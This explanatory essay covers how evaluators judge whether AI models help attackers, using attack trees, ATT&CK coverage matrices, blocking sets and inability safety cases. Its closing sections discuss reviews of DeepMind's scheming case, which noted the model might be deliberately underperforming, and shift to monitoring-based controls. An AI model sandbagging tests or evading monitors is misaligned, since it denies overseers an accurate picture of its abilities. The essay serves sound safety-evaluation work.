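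The larger number of steps is also weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. ThreatForest listed exactly 12 threats for every application, from a chatbot to a car factory, so the system's design probably sets that number. It builds the tree for each threat separately, so one stolen account that helps with two threats can appear twice. Some steps are only preconditions, such as an insider already having access to a database. In one tree, the system matched that precondition to the technique "Serverless Execution". Because 71% of the matches were wrong, the count of 89 techniques is weak evidence of completeness too.

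An evaluator also can't read the number of routes from the results, because Leo and colleagues treat every path from the goal down to a basic step as a complete attack. Below an AND node, the attacker needs several of those paths together.

The most common fault in the system's threat descriptions was a reference to a part of the application that didn't exist, but Leo and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened. The model's single answers never included an invented ATT&CK identifier, though some gave the wrong name for a real one.

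The quality scores came from three AI raters and an AI checker that could confirm or lower their scores. They judged each tree's completeness, among other things. They had a description of the application but no list of the attacks the tree should include, so their task was much like the one the students and mechanics did badly. AI raters may be better at it, but the study doesn't test this.

### Whether several models count as several analysts

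Running the same model twice doesn't provide the second analyst that capture-recapture requires. The two answers may differ, but both will lack any route the model can't produce. Changing the instructions may help more. Leo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bhatia, Singhal and Jha, which found that models' success at identifying threats to real cloud systems depended heavily on the prompts.

Models from different companies are probably more independent, but they are trained on much of the same public text, including ATT&CK. Leo and colleagues rescored 56 items with a model from another family, and 97.6% of its scores were within one level of the originals on a five-level scale. They acknowledge that both families may still miss the same things. Agreement on scores is also only indirect evidence of whether models miss the same routes, since two models can agree about a tree they are given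 and still miss different routes when they draw their own.

An evaluator could test this directly with attacks that became public after the models' training data ended. Suppose there are 20 such attacks, and two models, without access to the reports, each list 12 of them. If the models find attacks independently, they should have about 12 × 12 / 20 = 7 in common and together find about 17 of the 20. If they have 11 in common, they together find only 13, and the second model has added just one attack. Two models that overlap this much provide little more evidence about what is missing than one model would.

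Recent incidents can also serve as one of the two lists in a capture-recapture estimate. They don't depend on what a model or an analyst remembers, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so it seems best to combine different kinds of source. For the payment tree, the sources might be a language model, a fraud investigator and recent court cases.

### When to stop and what to report

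Analysts are poor judges of how much they have missed, so it helps to choose a stopping rule before starting. One reasonable rule is to continue until two new sources in a row add no step that the attackers could use, even with the model's help. A source could be another analyst, a catalogue or a collection of incidents.

By this rule, the payment tree isn't finished, because ATT&CK added steps h and i, and MITRE's fraud framework then added step j.

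A run of successful attacks that all use known methods is limited evidence that the list is complete. After 20 such attacks in a row, the chance that the next one uses a new method could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Getting that upper limit below 1% would take about 300 in a row.

Before stopping, the analyst can also check for the kinds of failure that experts often overlook. Slovic and colleagues list several, including human error, people's reactions to safety measures and single causes that defeat several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the safety systems' control cables ran too close together. Similarly, in step j of the payment tree, one false entry in a supplier's stored bank details gets past both approvals.

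The final report should give the estimated number of missing steps and explain where it came from. For example:

> Two analysts worked separately, both using version 20 of ATT&CK, and listed 25 steps between them. The overlap between their lists suggests that at least 5 more steps exist. Neither analyst consulted bank fraud investigators or looked at attacks by employees.

Readers tend to overlook a general category such as "other routes", so the last sentence names the places where nobody has looked. If tests close every route on the list, this shows only that the model doesn't open any *listed* route to the attackers, unless the tests also closed a bottleneck that the missing routes would have to pass through.

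## Marking which techniques the tests cover

After listing the steps, an evaluator marks which of them the tests examine, and how well. A coverage matrix records this with a row for each step, a column for each test, and a grade wherever a test examines a step. The matrix is quick to draw but easy to misread, especially when someone reduces it to a percentage.

### A matrix for the payment tree

The payment tree now has ten steps. Suppose an evaluator has five tests of whether an AI model would help criminals to carry them out:

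- **Quiz:** the model answers 100 multiple-choice questions about fraud and computer security.
- **Email task:** the model writes three kinds of supplier email (a new invoice, a reminder about an unpaid one and a notice of new bank details), and accounts staff judge whether they would act on them.
- **Login task:** the model writes one message asking an employee to re-enter a password.
- **Hacking tasks:** the model tries to exploit 20 flaws of various kinds in copies of payment software.
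- **Simulated fraud:** the model researches an invented company, finds out who approves its payments and emails a volunteer who plays the accounts clerk.

Five grades are enough for most purposes. A blank cell means the test doesn't examine the step. "Knowledge" means the model only answers questions about the step. "One task" means the model carries out the step in isolation by one procedure, and "several" means it does so by several procedures. "Full attack" means the step comes up during a complete attack, so the model has to work with the results of its earlier steps.

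| Step | Quiz | Email task | Login task | Hacking tasks | Simulated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a.** Learn who approves payments | Knowledge | | | | Full attack |
| **b.** Write a supplier email | Knowledge | Several | | | Full attack |
| **c.** Imitate an executive's voice | | | | | |
| **d.** Obtain a login by deception | Knowledge | | One task | | |
| **e.** Exploit the payment software | Knowledge | | | Several | |
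| **f.** Pass the second approval | Knowledge | | | | |
| **g.** Bribe an employee | | | | | |
| **h.** Take over a supplier's mailbox | Knowledge | | | | |
| **i.** Appear as an executive on video | | | | | |
| **j.** Change stored bank details | | | | | |

The simulated fraud shows whether the model can do step a and then use the result, but only for one invented company and one way of researching it. "Full attack" therefore isn't simply a better grade than "several", and it is worth keeping the whole row instead of reducing it to a single score. The evaluator should also give the "full attack" grade only for steps the model reached. If the model never finds out who approves payments, it never writes the email, and the simulation provides no evidence about step b.

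The grade "several" depends on what counts as a different procedure. Three emails that differ only in the supplier's name count as one. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from network defence, where an attacker can learn how a computer connects to its network by running either the Windows program ipconfig or a PowerShell command. A defender who watches only for ipconfig has covered one procedure and missed another. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has started a catalogue of behaviourally distinct ways to perform ATT&CK techniques. It describes them by how they interact with a computer system, so it should help with step e but probably not with imitating a voice.

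### Keep the results in a separate table

A filled cell means only that somebody ran a test. The email task fills the same cell whether the staff believed every email or none, so the evaluator needs a second table for the results:

| Test | Model and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Model 1, February 2026 | 88 of 100 answers correct |
| Email task | Model 1, February 2026 | Staff believed 31 of 50 emails |
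| Login task | Model 1, March 2026 | The model refused |
| Hacking tasks | Model 2, September 2026 | The model exploited 3 of 20 flaws |
| Simulated fraud | Model 2, September 2026 | The clerk agreed to pay in 2 of 10 attempts |

The login task counts as coverage of step d, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have written a convincing message. Someone who rephrased the request might have got one. The security company NetSPI advises defenders to record whether they logged each tested procedure, detected it, raised an alert and responded. Someone evaluating an AI model could similarly record whether it refused, tried and failed, partly succeeded or completed the step.

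The test dates matter too. If the company is deciding whether to release Model 2, only steps a, b and e have been tested on the right model. Jon Baker, who worked at MITRE for 23 years before joining the security company AttackIQ, advises defenders to treat coverage as unknown if nobody has tested it recently (*What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean?*, Security Boulevard). For AI models, a result showing that the model failed at a step goes out of date faster than one showing that it succeeded, because a newer model can usually do what its predecessor could, even if it refuses more often.

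### One matrix, four percentages

Step coverage, the share of steps with at least one test, is 60% here. It falls quickly if the evaluator sets a higher standard:

| What counts as covered | Steps | Step coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Any test | a, b, d, e, f, h | 60% |
| At least one practical task | a, b, d, e | 40% |
| Several procedures or a full attack | a, b, e | 30% |
| A full attack | a, b | 20% |

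None of these figures measures how many routes the tests have ruled out, because that depends on the steps tested and the results. A reader who sees only "60% coverage" also can't tell which standard the evaluator used.

### What three security products cover

Sellers of security software have advertised coverage percentages for years. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the basis for these percentages in endpoint detection products, which watch a company's computers for signs of an attack. These products still rely largely on rules that each search for a particular pattern of activity. Analysts usually label each rule by hand with the ATT&CK techniques it relates to. For example, one Carbon Black rule looks for somebody using a Windows utility to clear a computer's logs, and has the label "Indicator Removal".

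Virkud and colleagues collected the labelled rules of three commercial products in October 2022 and compared them with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 14 tactics and 191 techniques. They ignored sub-techniques, so one rule anywhere within a technique was enough to count it as covered.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Tactics with a rule | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
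| Techniques with a rule | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
| Techniques with a high-risk rule | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |
| Techniques with a high-severity rule | 46% | No severity scores | 26% |

Weak coverage is harder to see in a matrix with broader rows. The products covered almost all of the tactics but only about half of the techniques. Two of them, Splunk and Elastic, give rules a risk score that combines the damage an attack could do with how likely an alert is to be real. When Virkud and colleagues removed the rules with low or medium scores, technique coverage halved for both products, but tactic coverage fell only from 14 to 13 for Splunk and from 13 to 12 for Elastic.

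Some of the low-risk rules do very little. One Splunk rule raises an alert whenever anybody uses curl or wget, common programs for downloading files. Splunk gives the rule a risk score of 1 out of 100, but it still counts as coverage of Ingress Tool Transfer, the technique of bringing tools into a victim's network. At the other extreme, Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique. A simple coverage matrix would show each case as one filled cell.

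The filter depends on the vendors' opinions of their own rules. Carbon Black's smaller fall, to 46%, came from filtering by severity instead of risk. But Virkud and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sigma, a collection of 2,195 rules written by volunteers. Its coverage fell from 79% of techniques to 62% when they removed the less critical rules.

### Why 53 techniques had no rule

Together, the three products had rules for 138 of the 191 techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of the other 53 and looked for reasons a vendor might have left them out, sometimes finding more than one for the same technique. The last column below is a judgement about AI tests, which the study didn't consider.

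| Likely reason for having no rule | Techniques | Would it prevent an AI test? |
|---|---|---|
| Known ways of detecting it work badly, for example because of false alarms | 21 | No |
| It targets systems other than ordinary computers, such as cloud servers | 13 | No |
| It depends on the software each customer uses | 9 | No |
| MITRE's advice on detecting it is vague | 9 | No |
| It happens on other people's platforms, such as social media | 8 | No |
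| Detecting it means following a chain of events | 4 | No |
| It involves hardware or other low-level behaviour | 3 | Sometimes |
| It involves removable media, such as USB drives | 3 | Sometimes |
| It depends on human behaviour | 1 | Sometimes |
| The researchers found no reason | 2 | Unclear |

Most of these reasons concern detection, so coverage of about 50% doesn't indicate how much an AI evaluator should cover. The difference is clearest for preparations that attackers make outside the victim's network. The three products together had rules for 4 of the 10 techniques in Reconnaissance and 2 of the 7 in Resource Development. A company can't easily see a criminal reading its staff's social media pages, but an evaluator can ask a model to do that research on an invented company. These two columns also matter more for AI tests, because attackers use models heavily for preparation, as Anthropic's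 study of banned accounts found.

Some cells can't be tested. Baker's examples are techniques that require physical access or might destroy something. Similarly, AI evaluators can test whether a model helps criminals choose an employee to bribe, but not whether a real employee would take the money. The evaluator should mark such a cell "can't test", give the reason and keep it in the total. Dropping step g from the payment matrix would raise step coverage from 60% to 67%, although attackers could use bribery as easily as before.

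### Different labels for the same attack

Virkud and colleagues also checked whether vendors use the same labels for the same threats. They found 37 threats, such as particular viruses, software flaws and hacking groups, that were named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label. The products agreed completely on only one threat and shared 37 of 296 labels (12.5%).

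This somewhat overstates the disagreement. A hacking group does many things, so two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its behaviour. But Virkud and colleagues also found rules that detect the same behaviour under different labels. One command, which attackers can use to take over another user's rights, would set off a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label the command Access Token Manipulation, while Splunk labels it both Command and Scripting Interpreter and Create or Modify System Process, and all three labels are defensible.

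In another case, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labeled its rule with a technique from the tactic Command and Control, and Splunk used one from Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic would think the attacker was trying to control the computer, while an analyst using Splunk would think the attacker was stealing data.

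Inconsistent labels can make two products seem to complement each other. If Elastic and Splunk each had only the nslookup rule, each matrix would mark a different technique as covered, and a buyer would think the two products together covered both, even though they detect almost the same thing. The same could happen when an AI company combines its own tests with an outside evaluator's.

A single test can also fill several cells. Virkud and colleagues found that 15.5% of the commercial rules had more than one technique label, and one Splunk rule had six. NetSPI gives the example of a command that changes one Windows setting but falls under two techniques and three tactics.

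A MITRE employee told Virkud and colleagues that the variety may not be a problem and could even be good. That seems right when an experienced analyst uses the labels to explain an attack, since several descriptions can be true at once. But the variety makes the number of filled cells hard to interpret.

The payment tree has the same problem. Step b could go under Generate Content because the model writes the email, under Impersonation because it poses as a supplier, or under Phishing. It is safer to use the tree's steps as rows and note the ATT&CK label beside each one. The evaluator should also describe each test in a sentence so that readers can judge the match. Automatic labelling isn't yet a solution, since most of ThreatForest's matches were wrong.

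### How the percentage changes when the tests don't

A coverage percentage also depends on how many techniques are on the list. The three products covered 48–55% of the techniques in version 11, but the same counts would be only 41–46% of the 227 techniques in version 20. The comparison is rough because MITRE has merged and split some techniques since version 11.

Relabelling has less obvious effects. Until April 2026, ATT&CK had separate techniques for posing as a trusted person or organisation (MITRE's *Impersonation*, 2023) and forging an email sender's details (MITRE's *Email Spoofing*, 2025). A fake supplier email might involve both. Version 19 made them sub-techniques of a new technique, according to MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026).

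Suppose two evaluators use the same list of ten techniques, which includes Impersonation and Email Spoofing. The first has tested five of them, including Impersonation but not Email Spoofing. The second has tested those five and Email Spoofing.

| Tests | Before version 19 | After version 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and four others | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Impersonation, Email Spoofing and four others | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |

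One score has risen and the other has fallen, although nobody has run or withdrawn a test, and the more thorough evaluator no longer has the higher score. Counting sub-techniques as separate rows would keep the scores at 50% and 60%.

The new technique, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1684 Social Engineering*, is also very broad. It includes attackers who pose as executives, suppliers or help desks, by email or with an AI-generated voice, to get passwords reset or payments approved. Steps b, c, d and i of the payment tree could all fit there, so the email task alone would mark the cell as tested for all four.

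Updates to ATT&CK can also empty cells. Since MITRE split Defense Evasion, customers' own rules that still have a withdrawn label don't appear on Elastic's coverage grid, even though they detect the same things as before. MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) warns that lists matching defences to techniques soon become outdated. An evaluator comparing two years' coverage should recalculate both with the same version of ATT&CK.

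Better analysis can lower the score too. Before the evaluator searched the catalogues, the payment tree had seven steps, and the five tests covered five of them, or 71%. Adding steps h, i and j reduced coverage to 60%. An evaluator whose manager wants a high percentage therefore has a reason to stop looking for new steps.

### Tests that only fill cells

The easiest way to raise the score is to write more quiz questions. One question each about steps c, g, i and j would take step coverage from 60% to 100%, but the evaluator would learn almost nothing about whether the model can imitate an executive or help to bribe someone. A realistic test of step f, in which the model tries to get a payment past a second approver, would be much more informative, but it would leave the score at 60% because the quiz already counts as a test of that step.

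Security vendors face similar temptations. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 that had used ATT&CK in their advertising. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often choose products by advertised coverage and take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". The study doesn't show that any vendor wrote weak rules to fill cells, and the large gaps in all three products suggest that vendors don't put coverage above everything else. But a buyer who compares only percentages gives vendors no credit for replacing a weak rule with a good one.

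### What MITRE advises

MITRE itself discourages people from treating ATT&CK as a checklist. MITRE's *Get Started* gives three warnings:

- Don't aim for 100% coverage, because not every technique matters to every organisation.
- Don't shout "Bingo" and colour a box green after finding one way that an attacker performs a technique, because most techniques have several.
- Don't limit yourself to the matrix, because it contains only behaviour that somebody has observed.

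The warning against full coverage applies less strongly to AI tests. Strom and colleagues call it unrealistic to cover every technique, partly because attackers do many things that ordinary staff do too. A defender who raised an alert whenever somebody ran ipconfig would overwhelm the analysts with false alarms. An extra AI test takes time and money but doesn't make the other tests worse. Covering all 227 techniques would still be wasteful, since many have nothing to do with the harm being studied. But an evaluator should try to test all ten steps of the payment tree properly, because the analyst chose each one for its part in the fraud.

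According to Forrester's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card*, detecting one variation of a technique doesn't indicate how a defender would do against the others. Forrester would prefer a security team to name a particular tool it can detect, used by a group known to attack its industry. In the same way, "Model 2 exploited 3 of 20 flaws in payment software" is more useful than "our tests cover software exploitation".

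MITRE's advice isn't entirely consistent, because Strom and colleagues also suggest using ATT&CK to compare the coverage of similar products before buying one. Vendors apply the labels so differently that such a comparison could easily mislead a buyer who doesn't look at the procedures behind each cell. Strom and colleagues do say that anyone who maps their work to ATT&CK should be able to explain which procedures they cover.

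They also recommend ATT&CK for finding gaps in defences, and most of the criticism doesn't affect this use. Baker thinks that heat maps (matrices coloured by coverage) show gaps reasonably well, though not the depth, age or quality of coverage. If the labels are right, an empty cell means that the technique is untested, but a filled cell could represent anything from a single quiz question to a year of work. The evaluator can report from the payment matrix that nobody has tested voice imitation, video calls, bribery or changes to stored bank details, and that the only evidence about the second approval and the supplier's mailbox comes from a quiz that an older model took.

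## Choosing tests that leave no route open

A coverage matrix shows which steps nobody has tested, but an evaluator rarely has time to test them all. Which steps to test depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to support. To conclude that a model doesn't enable a group of attackers to reach the goal, the evaluator must find at least one step on every route that the attackers can't do even with the model's help. The tested steps must therefore form a blocking set, which is a set that includes at least one step from every route.

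### Two test plans for the payment tree

The original payment tree, with seven steps and five routes, shows the difference this makes. This time the attackers are poorer and less skilled. On their own they can write a convincing supplier email (b) and obtain a login by deception (d). They can't do the other five steps, and they have no money for a bribe.

One evaluator tests b, c, d, e and g, for a step coverage of 71%. Another tests only a and f, for 29%. Suppose the model fails every test in both plans:

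| Route | Tests of b, c, d, e and g | Tests of a and f |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | **Open** | Closed at a |
| {a, c} | Closed at c | Closed at a |
| {d, f} | **Open** | Closed at f |
| {e, f} | Closed at e | Closed at f |
| {g} | Closed at g | Closed by argument |

The larger plan leaves two routes open. The attackers can write the email without the model, so on {a, b} they lack only step a, and nobody has tested that. On {d, f} they can get the login, and nobody has tested f. The smaller plan closes four routes with two failures. That leaves the bribe, which the evaluator can close without a test by arguing that a model supplies no bribe money. (This assumes that the group can't use the model to raise the money some other way.)

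Steps b, c, d, e and g include at least one step from every route, and the larger plan would have worked against attackers who couldn't do b or d themselves. It doesn't work against this group, because the model's failure to write the email doesn't show that the attackers can't write it.

Before looking for a blocking set, the evaluator should therefore cross out every step that the attackers can do alone. Here that leaves {a}, {a, c}, {f}, {e, f} and {g}. Whatever closes {a} also closes {a, c}, and whatever closes {f} also closes {e, f}, so only a, f and g matter. Attackers with other skills require other tests:

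| What the attackers can do alone | Smallest set of steps that must be out of reach |
|---|---|
| Nothing | a, f, g |
| b and d | a, f, g |
| a and d | b, c, f, g |
| f | a, d, e, g |
| a and b | None, because they can already reach the goal |

In the last row, no test can close the goal, which was open before the model existed. The evaluator has to measure uplift instead.

A blocking set may also fail to close routes that are missing from the list. Searching the catalogues added {h}, {d, j} and {e, j} to the payment tree, and none of these contains a, f or g. To close every route on the longer list to the same group, the evaluator would need a, f, g, h and j. Closing h may be impossible, because people who can trick a company's staff into giving up a login can perhaps do the same to a supplier's staff.

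### Finding a small blocking set

Network defenders have a similar problem. They can't fix every flaw at once, so they want to know which few fixes would keep an intruder out. Jha, Sheyner and Wing studied this problem in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), using graphs that map every sequence of moves that takes an intruder to the goal. They call a set of attacks *critical* if the intruder can't reach the goal when none of them is available, so a critical set is the same as a blocking set.

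Jha and colleagues give a small example in which an intruder wants full control of a database computer, one of two computers behind a firewall. The intruder has four kinds of attack. Three are indispensable, so preventing any one of them would protect the database, and the fourth only helps the intruder avoid detection. Someone testing whether a model could help this intruder succeed could rule it out by showing that just one of the three indispensable attacks remains out of reach. Blocking sets are rarely so easy to see. When Jha and colleagues added two computers and four kinds of attack, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections.

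They proved that finding the smallest critical set is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. The difficulty hardly matters for a small tree. The longer payment tree has ten steps and therefore only 1,024 possible sets, which a computer can check immediately. A tree with 42 steps has over four trillion.

For larger problems, Jha and colleagues suggest a *greedy* method:

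1. Choose the step that appears on the most open routes.
2. Cross those routes off the list.
3. Repeat until no routes remain.

The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest possible set. Suppose there are six routes, with step x on routes 1 to 3, y on routes 4 to 6, and z on routes 2 to 5. The method chooses z first because it closes four routes, and then needs both x and y to close routes 1 and 6. Choosing only x and y would have closed all six.

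If no step is on more than *d* routes, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d* times as large as the smallest possible set. This limit is about 1.8 times when *d* is 3 and about 5.2 times when *d* is 100.

The method works well on the attack with 14 stages and three ways to complete each, which has 4.8 million routes. After choosing one way to complete a stage, an evaluator using the method chooses the other two ways to complete the same stage. If the model fails all three tests, every route is blocked, although the tests cover only 7% of the steps. An evaluator who tested two of the three ways at every stage would cover 67% of the steps with 28 tests, but one route would remain open even if the model failed them all.

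Relying on a single stage is risky, though. If the analyst overlooked a fourth method there, the list is missing about 1.6 million routes, all of which avoid the tested steps. It makes sense to choose a stage where the analyst has good reason to think the list of methods is complete, even if that takes a few more tests.

Al Ghazo and Kumar, in *Critical Attacks Set Identification in Attack Graphs for Computer and SCADA/ICS Networks*, look for small critical sets in the networks that run industrial equipment, whose owners often lack the time and money to fix everything. These defenders can make a step impossible by patching a flaw, but an evaluator who tests a step only finds out whether the model can do it. If the model can, that step doesn't block any route, and the evaluator has to look for another step that blocks the same routes. In the payment example, no other step on {a, b} would block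 the low-skilled group, so if the model can do a, the route is open.

### How the errors add up

A test can show that a step is probably out of reach, but it can't prove it. Even 20 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 14%, which would give attackers a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

Suppose that each conclusion that a step is out of reach (each "cannot") is wrong 10% of the time, and that the errors are independent. A conclusion that relies on two of them has a 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 19% chance of including at least one error. With five, the chance is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%. If the errors aren't independent, the chance can be higher or lower:

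| Number of "cannots" | Errors always occur together | Errors are independent | Errors never occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% | 50% |

This is a reason to prefer a small blocking set. Running more tests does no harm, but a conclusion that depends on five results being right is weaker than one that depends on two, if the results are equally reliable. In the payment example, a single error about a or f would leave a route open, because the attackers can already do every other step in that route.

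Simple sums like these can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidence in each part of an argument, or adding up the doubts, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) does not recommend either for general use, because the results are very low and take little account of how the argument works. One claim may support another by covering different circumstances, or by covering the same ones in a different way. The same is true of blocking sets. The "cannots" for a and f close different routes, so both must be right, whereas the "cannot" for either a or c would be enough to close {a, c}.

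### When to block a route twice

If an evaluator tests two steps on a route and finds both out of reach, and each result has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. But the errors may not be independent. If half of them come from a flaw that the two tests share, such as poor instructions to the model, the chance that both results are wrong is about 5%.

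Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed a simplified safety-critical software system supported by two arguments: it had passed its tests without a failure, and somebody had verified it against its specification. In one reasonably plausible case, adding the verification argument cut the doubt to a third. The reduction is useful but much smaller than it would be if the two arguments were independent. If the specification is wrong, the standard that testers use to recognise failures may be wrong too.

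Engineers had similar hopes when they ran several separately written versions of a program and chose the output by vote. Knight and Leveson examined whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Looking back at this kind of research, Littlewood and Wright call independence "extremely elusive".

They also found that a second argument can lower confidence even when it entirely supports the claim. For example, a model might fail to research a company and then fail a much easier task that its predecessor could do. Both failures support the claim that the model can't do the research, but the second makes it more likely that the test is broken or that the model isn't trying.

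Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro had two blocks of this kind, stealth and situational awareness. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on that argument, lists among its objections that two inability claims rest on the same testing method rather than on independent evaluations. The two blocks also don't protect against a route that needs neither stealth nor situational awareness, such as the one CrowdStrike's faulty update took.

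A route is probably worth blocking twice when the harm is severe, the existing test is a poor imitation of the real step, or many routes depend on the same result. The evaluator can test another step on the route or test the same step in a different way. In the payment example, testing steps c and e as well would give {a, c} and {e, f} a second block, but {a, b} and {d, f} would still depend on one result each. A better use of the time would be to test step a in a different way, such as by asking volunteers to research a company with and without the model.

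A second block elsewhere on the route can also protect against missing steps. Suppose the attackers couldn't obtain a login themselves, and the evaluator had shown that d, e and f were all out of reach. If the evaluator then learned from the fraud catalogue that changing stored bank details (j) could replace f, the new routes {d, j} and {e, j} would already be closed.

### Testing a step or the whole route

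An evaluator can test one step at a time or ask the model to carry out a complete attack, which is an *end-to-end* test. The results support different conclusions:

| | The model succeeds | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Step test** | The step is within reach, but the route is open only if the others are too | Every route through the step is closed, if the test was fair and the attackers can't do the step with any help the model gives |
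| **End-to-end test** | The route is open, at least against similar targets | The model didn't complete this route in this setting, but attackers might do so by helping at the step where it got stuck |

A failed end-to-end test is weak evidence of inability. A model with a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps has a 35% chance of completing all ten, so it will usually fail the test even though it is good at every step. A person who stepped in at the right moment could turn many of those failures into successes. The evaluator should therefore record where each attempt stopped and let the model continue from there with help.

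Separate successes at every step are also inconclusive, because the model may be unable to carry out the steps in sequence. The two simulated frauds in which the clerk agreed to pay are better evidence that {a, b} is open than separate successes at a and b would have been. Failures on other routes don't weaken that evidence.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect inability arguments. A direct argument relies on a test of the dangerous action itself. For manipulation, a realistic test needs human participants, which makes it expensive. An indirect argument shows that the model lacks a skill the action requires, such as planning or working out what other people believe. This is often cheaper, but it holds only if the action does require the skill, just as a step test works only if there is no way around the step.

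An evaluator can sensibly start with an end-to-end test of the route that seems easiest for the attackers. If the model completes it, that route is open, and the evaluator can stop trying to prove that every route is closed. If the model fails, step tests on a blocking set can show whether that route and the others are closed.

### The cyber inability safety case

A safety case puts this reasoning into a form that others can check. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in industries that use them keep them up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for an AI system by listing dangerous capabilities as "red lines" and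 giving evidence that the system doesn't cross them, but it doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient.

The template by Goemans and colleagues works this out in detail for cyberattacks. For each combination of attacker, method and target, the developer chooses practice tasks and sets the score at which the model would count as giving real help. Ideally, the developer bases that score on how well people at different skill levels do on the same tasks with only an internet search. In the tests, a person can work with the model, or the model can work as an agent, with or without human hints. An attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent, so testing only conversations with the model could miss a route.

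The developer must also show that the tests brought out the model's full ability. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to give the model tools, train it on relevant examples and keep improving the instructions until further changes bring little gain. Evaluators do all this without safeguards in place, so that a refusal isn't counted as inability.

In the worked example, the model must do poorly at both finding flaws and exploiting them. Either weakness is enough to block an attack that needs both skills. But attackers can also use a flaw that somebody has already published, and then only the model's weakness at exploitation blocks them.

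Each time the template divides a claim into parts, it needs another claim that no part is missing. The support for these claims varies:

| The developer claims to have identified every relevant… | Support in the template |
|---|---|
| Kind of cyberattack | True by definition, because every attack is either conventional or novel |
| Combination of attacker, method and target | Risk analysis, work by outside authorities and external review |
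| Aspect of the practice tasks | Assumed |
| Way of running the tests | Expert input |
| Reason why a test might underestimate the model | Assumed |

The definition in the top row puts every attack that nobody has thought of into the "novel" category, which the developer can't test, so routes can still be missing. Goemans and colleagues propose to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears and, if necessary, take the system offline. They acknowledge that harm may come too quickly for this, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. An openly released model can't be withdrawn at all, because anyone can keep a copy. The list may also omit known methods, since governments keep some secret for national security.

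*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident a developer could be in the fallback of detecting a novel attack and taking the system offline within seven days. The developer would have up to one day to detect the attack, five more to revise the safety case and another to shut the system down. The argument has seven parts, counting these claims and the assumptions that connect them to the evidence. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part. This calculation assumes the parts are independent, although they may share staff and a budget. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could justify figures close to 99.3% for attacks nobody has yet seen.

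Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of the language model GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely various objections were to hold. The average estimate was 66% that evaluators would choose biased tasks under pressure, and 73% that attackers would have data that made the tests misleading. The answers changed little when the researchers repeated the exercise, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so the results work better as a list of things to check than as probabilities. More usefully, the researchers recommend explicitly asking outsiders to find flaws. They cite a missile defence system where external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

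*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows how much such a reviewer can find in an AI developer's argument. The six reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the claim the safety case needed, that the model lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, and hadn't said clearly which tools and memory it would have in use. The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone can't justify a decision with such high stakes.

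### When the model passes

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write the cyber template. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes inability as the unstated argument whenever someone uses capability tests to show that a system is safe. AISI thought the template gave a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but expected confidence in it to fall as test scores approached the danger level, where small errors in the tests or thresholds matter more.

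Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a 32-step cyberattack on a company network. A developer can hardly use such a model's failures on separate exercises to argue that it cannot attack a comparable network.

Developers then need to argue from safeguards instead, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* takes this approach to revise DeepMind's case. It says that many of the objections "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" but matter less when the case relies mainly on controls. It also says there is a strong case for removing the inability branch. AISI expects arguments from safeguards to keep some inability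 claims, such as the claim that the model can't cause harm intentionally.

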